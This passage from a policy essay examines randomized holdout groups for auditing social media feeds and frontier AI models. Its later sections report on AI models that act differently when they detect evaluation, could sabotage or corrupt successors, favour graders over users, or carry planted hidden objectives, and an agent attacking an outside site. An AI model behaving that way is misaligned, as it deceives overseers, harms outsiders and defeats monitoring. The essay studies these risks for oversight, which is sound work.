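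Holdout members would also miss improvements. The bill lets the attorney general exempt changes that reduce "direct and immediate harms" to users without increasing engagement or revenue. The limit on engagement and revenue stops a company from exempting profitable changes by calling them safety measures, but it could also deny holdout members real protections. Facebook's quality terms seem to have reduced activity at first and increased it after two years, so they might have qualified for an exemption at launch but not later. It would be better to judge an exemption by the harm that holdout members would otherwise suffer.

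Companies could also game the comparison. The current feed looks better if users in the holdout have a worse experience, so a company has little reason to fix bugs in the old version. It could also replace the holdout every 12 months. If anger rose by half a point a year, the company would report half a point each time, and nobody would see the 2-point rise over four years. Overlapping holdouts that each run for several years would prevent this.

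In a lawsuit over Minnesota's existing disclosure law, the technology trade group NetChoice (2025) argues that the law takes trade secrets without compensation. This objection is somewhat persuasive when a company must describe each experiment, since the description could reveal an unreleased feature. It is much weaker when a company must only publish averages for two groups, since a competitor would learn little from them about how the ranking works.

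Auditing the results poses a harder privacy problem than publishing them. An average over thousands of people reveals almost nothing about any of them, but an auditor needs individual records to check it, and these may include years of answers about mood. The auditor could analyze the records on the company's computers, with names removed, and take away only group totals. Small subgroups would still need protection, because a total for five people can expose one of them.

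### What the Digital Services Act provides

The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Several of these duties would help someone run or check a holdout.

| Duty | What it provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce systemic risks (Articles 34 and 35) | A reason to study the effects of a recommender | The platform can choose another method |
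| Independent audit (Article 37) | A yearly outside check on compliance | The auditor can examine a holdout only if there is one |
| A feed option without profiling (Article 38) | An alternative feed for comparison | Users choose it themselves |
| Data access for researchers (Article 40) | Data for studying systemic risks | Nobody assigns users to feeds at random |

None of these articles expressly requires a randomized experiment. Article 35 lists testing algorithms among the measures a platform may take, but testing includes ordinary two-week A/B tests. In its recommendations on how to apply the law, the Knight-Georgetown Institute argues that long-term holdouts "should be considered as a leading tool" for assessing and reducing risk, and that auditors should check how platforms construct them. The European Commission could perhaps decide that a particular platform cannot assess its risks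 properly without a holdout, but that would be a new step.

The rules on data access are most useful where a company already has a holdout, because even complete access would be of little help if the company had never assigned anyone at random. Article 40(12), the provision the institute cites, covers publicly accessible data, so it would not reveal who was in the control group. Under Article 40(4), approved researchers can request data that isn't public, which could include a holdout's assignments and outcomes. The platform can object that disclosure would endanger trade secrets or security.

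Researchers could create their own control group by inviting a random half of their volunteers to switch to the option without profiling. If the invitation raises the share using that feed by c, the experiment needs 1/c² times as many people as it would if everybody complied. In the 2023 experiment on X, which paid its participants, c was about 0.7, which roughly doubles the sample. If an unpaid invitation persuades one person in ten, the sample must be 100 times as large. This would also be a withdrawal experiment for most people, and the alternative feed might still rank posts by their general popularity.

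### Disclosure rules in US states

Minnesota requires platforms to publish the results of experiments, but not to run any particular kind. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025), a platform must describe every product experiment conducted on 1,000 or more users. For each version tested, it must report how much people viewed or engaged with three kinds of content:

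- content that users consider high or low quality
- content that does or does not fit their stated preferences
- content that violates the platform's policies

A persistent holdout would presumably count as a product experiment, but the statute doesn't require the platform to report its effect on anger, sleep or total time spent, or to have the results audited externally. The statute defines a user as an account holder located in Minnesota, which has about 1.7% of the US population. A test spread evenly across the country would therefore reach the threshold at around 60,000 American users. Most tests that could detect a small effect would be larger than that.

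Ravi Iyer, who worked at Facebook for four years and helped design the law, calls sharing internal data "particularly valuable" in The Boston Globe's *Surgeon General wants social media limits* (2024). Complete disclosure would also improve the public evidence on long-term effects, because companies could no longer publish only the experiments that made them look good.

The law took effect on July 1, 2025, a day after NetChoice sued to block it. NetChoice argues that forcing companies to reveal how they select posts violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Minnesota Attorney General Keith Ellison replied in The Minnesota Star Tribune's *‘Speech-police regime’* (2025) that companies had tested addictive algorithms on Minnesotans "effectively in secret". In July 2026, NetChoice's case page still listed nothing after the complaint. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111--H.F.No.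 4138* amended the law that year but left the rule on experiments unchanged.

A ruling in California may weaken the free-speech argument. MLex reported in August 2026 that a federal judge had refused to block a state law limiting personalized feeds. The judge described the feeds' algorithms as more like a mirror of users' interests than an expressive choice. That decision doesn't bind a court in Minnesota, and a law requiring companies to publish information raises different questions from one limiting their feeds.

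Legislators in two states have introduced bills that would require holdouts, both closely based on the institute's model.

| Measure | What platforms must disclose | Long-term holdout required? | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota's existing law | Experiments on 1,000 or more users | No | Took effect July 2025; NetChoice has sued |
| Minnesota SF 4380 and HF 3980 | Yearly holdout results | Yes | In committee, June 2026 |
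| Illinois SB 3454 | Yearly holdout results | Yes | In committee, May 2026 |
| Alabama HB 171 | The algorithm's inputs and their weights | Apparently not | Introduced for the 2026 session |

The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4380* (2026) would let users claim at least $5,000 each per violation. A platform that broke the rules once for each of 3 million users in the state could owe $15 billion. The Illinois General Assembly's *Better Social Media Feeds Act* (2026) relies on the state's existing consumer fraud law instead. It would take effect in January 2027 but give the attorney general until January 2028 to write the rules for holdouts. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026) says Alabama's bill adopts the institute's ideas about transparency and user control.

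No state appears to have enacted a holdout requirement by late 2026. Minnesota's two-year legislative session is nearly over, so supporters there will probably have to reintroduce their bills in 2027.

### What an auditor would need

The bills promise auditors full access but don't specify what they should check. An auditor would first have to confirm that the platform chose the holdout at random. Platforms commonly combine each account number with a secret value, called a seed, and use a formula to turn the result into an apparently random number. Accounts with numbers in the lowest 1% go into the holdout. With the seed and the list of accounts, an auditor can recompute every assignment and check it against a log of which version each account received. The auditor should also choose the seed. Otherwise, a platform could try many seeds and keep one that put unusually angry people in the holdout,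 which would make its feed look calming.

The size of the group is another useful check. If a platform assigns 1% of 200 million accounts, it should get about 2 million, with a standard deviation of

√(200,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 1,400

If the data contain only 1.99 million, the shortfall is about seven standard deviations, far too large to be chance. Perhaps the company deleted inactive accounts from one group but not the other, which could bias every later comparison.

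Before the experiment begins, the company should register the outcomes it will measure, its method of analysis and the date of each report with the regulator. The auditor should add some outcomes and keep them sealed until the results are in. Sealing them lets the regulator confirm that nobody chose them afterwards and stops product teams from tuning the feed to do well on them.

The auditor also needs evidence that the two groups differed only in their feeds. The company should give both groups the same number of surveys and the same moderation, and keep a dated log of exceptions such as Meta's emergency changes in 2020. The holdout's old software is harder to deal with because it may be slow. One remedy is a third random group that gets the current ranking on the holdout's software. Suppose mean anger is 42 among ordinary users, 43 in this third group and 41 in the holdout. The published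 difference between ordinary users and the holdout would be 1 point, but comparing the two groups on the same software gives a ranking effect of 2 points. The published figure is too low because the slow software raises the holdout's anger by 1 point.

The auditor needs each person's outcomes, including missing answers and records of people who left, to check that the company counted everyone it originally assigned to a group. Averages supplied by the company, like the aggregated data Twitter offered outsiders, are not enough.

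These checks concern whether the measured effect is real, but to investigate an objective, an auditor also needs a record of every version the company tested, how it scored and whether the company launched it. In the earlier example, where changes in clicks and anger had a correlation of 0.3, launched versions raised anger by an average of 0.024 points and rejected versions would have lowered it by the same amount, a difference of 0.048. If each test measured anger with a standard error of 0.71, a comparison of 5,000 launched and 5,000 rejected versions would have a standard error of about 0.014, small enough to detect that difference. The auditor should measure anger in people whose clicks did not influence the launch decision, because chance can make the same people look both angrier and more active.

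Even with such a pattern, the anger could be a by-product, and the auditor would need the company to run a blocking test to find out. The model bill gives auditors access to a platform's information and operations, but it doesn't clearly let them order a new experiment.

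## What holdouts can and cannot do for frontier model oversight

The holdout bills apply to recommender systems, but a developer could run the same kind of experiment on a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Like a feed, these models can harm people by influencing them, but they can also cause harm when they write software, carry out long tasks with little supervision and help develop new models. A holdout is good at measuring the influence on users but of little use for measuring most of the other harms.

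### Effects that no transcript shows

Suppose someone asks an assistant for advice about a job offer, then a quarrel with a sister, then a medical bill. A year later, this person rarely decides anything without asking the assistant first. A reviewer who read all the conversations would find only sensible answers, and couldn't know how the same year would have gone with an older model.

A random group that stays on the older model provides that comparison. Suppose, to invent some figures, that 60% of this group made their last important decision without consulting an AI, compared with 58% of people who had the current model. If the developer surveyed 20,000 people in each group, the standard error of the difference would be about half a percentage point, so the two-point difference would be clear. Among a billion users, that difference would amount to 20 million people.

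Changes in belief can be just as hard to see. If a model argues one side of a policy debate slightly more persuasively, auditors can find the slant by asking it many versions of the same question. But users may ignore the slant, and only comparing groups of people can show whether it changed their opinions.

A holdout also works even if nobody knows the model's objectives or trusts its self-reports. The survey can detect whether people become more dependent on the new model, even if the model would deny encouraging this.

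### A design that could work

At each major release, the developer would keep a random 100,000 accounts on the previous model for a year and compare them with 100,000 accounts that get the new one. If one person in eight answered a survey, the developer could reliably detect a difference of about 0.035 standard deviations. For an assistant with hundreds of millions of users, each group would be a tiny fraction of users. With a release every four months, three groups would be on older models at any time, so the developer could see which release had changed people.

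The developer would have to leave the new model off the frozen group's menu. Micah Carroll, who helped run the experiments on chatbots that manipulated only susceptible users, says people commonly switch models mid-conversation in ChatGPT. For work accounts, the developer should assign whole companies to one version, because colleagues share documents and copy one another's habits.

An old model is usually less capable, so a difference between the groups could come from the new model's abilities or from a tendency it picked up in training. A third randomly assigned group could help separate these causes by using a smaller current model that is about as capable as the old one but has had the new training. If dependence averaged 40 points with the old model, 43 with the new one and 42.5 with the small current one, most of the 3-point rise would come from the new training.

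As with other holdouts, the developer should survey people outside the product, including those who have stopped using it, and give safety fixes to every group. It should measure political beliefs and how people make decisions, as well as friendships and unaided skills.

### Rare failures and harm to outsiders

The worst failures of a frontier model may happen once. Suppose that 1% of use goes to the old model, and that an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, deletes a hospital's records. If only the new model could do this, it was certain to be the one responsible. If both models were equally dangerous, there was still a 99% chance that it would be the new one. The event therefore raises the odds that the new model is the more dangerous one by a factor of only

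1 / 0.99 ≈ 1.01

The absence of disasters is weak evidence that a system is safe. If a group completes a million independent tasks without a disaster, the 95% upper limit on the disaster rate is about 3 in a million. At 100 million tasks a day, a rate at that limit would produce about 300 disasters a day.

Developers can learn much more from a single failure by examining what the model did. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI didn't need a control group to recognize new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed. It suspended access and built new tests from what it had learned.

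Averages can also hide frequent harm if the model targets only some users, as the chatbot did in Carroll's experiments. The experiments included a description of each user's character, and critics objected that this made susceptible users too easy to find. Carroll replied that in preliminary follow-up experiments, models learned to identify such users without being told.

Agents also affect people who never chose to use them. In 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). A comparison between two groups of ChatGPT users would have missed the attack because Hugging Face was in neither group.

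The developer could count some harm to outsiders by tracing complaints back to the model responsible. Suppose each version completes 10 million tasks, and website owners report abuse 300 times for the new model and 200 times for the old one. The standard error of the difference is about √(300 + 200) ≈ 22, so chance is unlikely to explain a difference of 100. This would work for common nuisances such as spam, but only if the victims notice the harm and the developer can trace it.

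### Models at work inside the laboratory

A holdout of customers starts at release, when the developer's staff may already have used the model for months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise during this internal use. Apollo, which tests models for deception, gives the example of a misaligned model that tries to corrupt its successor. It says the Hugging Face incident also arose much too early in development for tests of the finished model to have caught it.

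A laboratory could run a small internal experiment, randomly assigning its staff's coding tasks to the new model or the previous one. It could then compare how often reviewers found a bug or a monitoring system flagged suspicious behavior with each model. With thousands of tasks a day, it would learn something useful about common faults within weeks.

Such a test has severe interference, however, because both models work on the same code and one model's mistakes affect the other's work. It is also a poor way to look for sabotage, because a model trying to corrupt its successor might need to succeed only once and could produce ordinary work the rest of the time.

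Outsiders have therefore begun to examine internal use directly. In early 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR assessed the risk from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning text.

### Short-lived models and too few non-users

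A year-long experiment can outlast the model it is about. Suppose that an assistant's effect on dependence has a half-life of three months and that the developer replaces the model after four. When the replacement arrives, the effect has reached

1 − 2^(−4/3) ≈ 60%

of its final size. If the replacement has the same tendency, dependence keeps growing, but no single model is responsible for all of it. The final result also comes too late to affect the decision to release the first model.

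Developers usually change how they train and choose models more slowly than they change the models themselves. The paired design described earlier, which compares versions trained with and without user ratings at every release, is therefore better suited to a year-long experiment than a frozen model. If the ratings-trained version made people more dependent in three successive releases, the developer would have good reason to expect the same of a fourth.

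More than a billion people now use AI, so it is too late to create a holdout of people who have never been exposed to any assistant. Someone who opens a new account may have used a rival's product for years, and even people who avoid assistants read text that others wrote with them. Holdouts can still show whether this year's model is worse for people than last year's, but they largely cannot measure the total effect of assistants on society.

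New features are an exception, because nobody has used them before they launch. A developer launching an agent to manage people's email could withhold it from a random group from the first day, as Twitter did with its ranked timeline.

### Could a model tell which group it was serving?

A capable model might treat people better if it could tell that researchers were measuring the results, which would make a harmful model look safe. The concern has some basis, since Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that joint work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behavior.

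It is harder to tell how often models recognize a test. OpenAI has built tests from real use of its products to make them more realistic. Carroll, who worked on them, says that models mentioned being tested in less than 0.01% of cases when nobody asked. But a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Asking models directly produces a higher figure, which Carroll thinks is probably far too high because the question itself suggests a test.

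In June 2026, OpenAI described a related method that replays earlier conversations with a new model to predict how it will behave after release. The method made models less likely to recognize that they were being tested, according to AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026). It also helped OpenAI find one kind of misbehavior before launch. A replay can show what the new model would say next, but not how a person would change after months of talking to it.

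Holdouts have an advantage over staged tests because the users and their problems are real, so the model has no staged situation to recognize. The developer can also keep the group assignments hidden from the model and wait until the conversations are over before randomly choosing whom to survey. The model could then improve its results only by treating everyone well, which is what the developer wants.

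That protects the measurement of everyday behavior. It doesn't help detect a model that behaves well in everyday use but would act differently given an unusual opportunity to do damage. If the opportunity never comes up during the experiment, all the groups will look fine.

### Searching for the objective itself

Auditors can instead investigate the model itself to find out what objective it is pursuing. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes a 2025 test of this approach, in which two research teams at Anthropic planted an objective in a model and challenged other researchers to find it.

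Developers train many assistants with a reward model, a second AI that scores answers by imitating human judges. Anthropic researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented these errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. Haiku also learned never to admit why it behaved this way.

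The model also exploited the other five errors, along with new ones that the researchers introduced only at test time. Nothing connected these behaviors except the model's belief that reward models would score them highly. This is much better evidence of an objective than any single behavior, because 47 separate habits would not have extended to the new cases.

Four teams who knew nothing about the training then investigated the model. After open-ended exploration, they learned of one odd behavior and had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. Only the three teams with access to the training data succeeded.

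One researcher on the fastest team found the revealing documents in 90 minutes using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. A simple search of the training data for text about unwanted AI behavior later worked equally well. But when the researchers started from a chocolate recipe, the simple search found only more recipes, while the autoencoders also pointed to reward-model errors. The researchers switched the relevant parts of the model on and off and confirmed that these parts caused it to add chocolate.

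The game was easier than a real audit in one important way, because some of the training documents described the flaw outright. If a model picked up an objective by trial and error, its training data might contain no such documents. All three teams with data succeeded, but this result is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 37%.

Because every team investigated a model with a hidden objective, the game also cannot show how often auditors would wrongly report one in a model that has none. Suppose that 10% of models have a hidden objective and that auditors detect three-quarters of them. If auditors also flag 2% of the models without one, about 81% of flagged models will have a hidden objective. If they flag 30%, only about 22% will. Future games should include some models with nothing to find, and some that have the same odd behaviors without a common objective behind them.

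Later work with real models has produced a result similar to the planted objective. Apollo Research reports that it and OpenAI have shown that models can increasingly favor what the grader prefers over what the user asked for as reinforcement learning (training by trial and error for reward) progresses. Nobody intends a model to learn this. A holdout might detect the consequences, such as work that looks better than it is, but would be unlikely to identify the grader as the cause.

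If Anthropic had released its model that added chocolate to recipes and kept a control group, it would probably have found more chocolate in the recipes given to people using the new model. With enough data, it might also have found some of the model's other 51 odd behaviors. It would still have needed an audit to discover that these behaviors had a single cause. But the audit could not show whether people minded the chocolate or cooked less because of it.

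| What might be wrong | Holdout of users | Search for an objective |
|---|---|---|
| Users slowly become dependent because the answers are so convenient | Good chance of detection | May find nothing, since no objective is involved |
| Training has favored answers that make users dependent | Detects the dependence but not its cause | May find the cause but not how many people it affects |
| The model would sabotage its successor if it could | Almost no chance | Some chance, with access to the model and its training |
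| The model has an objective that has not yet affected anyone | No chance | Some chance |

A clean audit is no reason to cancel a holdout, because a model with no hidden objective can still produce a harmful by-product. Auditors can also use holdout results to guide their work. If a holdout shows rising dependence, for example, they can search the training data and the model's internals for anything that rewards dependence, then test their explanation by retraining the model.

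### What outside assessors can see

Outsiders need access to a model's training to search for its objectives, and access to records of its users to check a holdout. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting "embedded" assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, so it would let evaluators see the information and report their conclusions.

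*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes terms that give six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in a few narrow categories, including customer data. METR can say publicly whether it considers a removal justified.

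OpenAI followed in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, in what its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls a pilot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of what most of these organizations will receive, and Transluce gives its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Main subject | What it can examine |
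|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk teams |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models subvert their developers' control | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, records of its behavior and monitoring data |
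| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Problems during training | The models' internal activity |

None of these lists includes randomized deployment data. METR's access at Anthropic is broad enough that it might include A/B test results, but the announced terms don't settle this. Removing customer data should not prevent METR from publishing averages for large groups, but it could keep outsiders from checking those averages against individual records.

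OpenAI gives assessors less than the "employee-like" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that there were no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says its six-week pilot is not comparable to employee-level access. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

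The new terms are still better in some respects. A year earlier, outside testers needed OpenAI's approval before publishing their work, as OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains. Apollo can now publish unfavorable findings, and if OpenAI removes confidential evidence, Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions.

Good access doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, not only the narrow categories it had announced in October. According to METR, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could share its main conclusions freely. Averages from a holdout would reveal much less to competitors, so they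 should be easier to publish.

The assessors focus mostly on deception, sabotage and monitoring, which is sensible because a holdout can reveal very little about them. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* similarly recommends that assessments cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, security controls on those agents and model alignment. It also recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter. Slow effects on users are not among these three priorities, so a developer could follow the advice and still leave outsiders with no way to check those effects.

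Adding holdouts would require little extra access, mainly to the assignment logs, survey results and launch records that any auditor of a holdout needs. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) notes that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see, so assessors could ask for these records now. Transluce can request more material during its pilot and will report what OpenAI declines to provide. Requesting the results of ChatGPT's randomized tests would take little effort and would show whether OpenAI is willing to share them.
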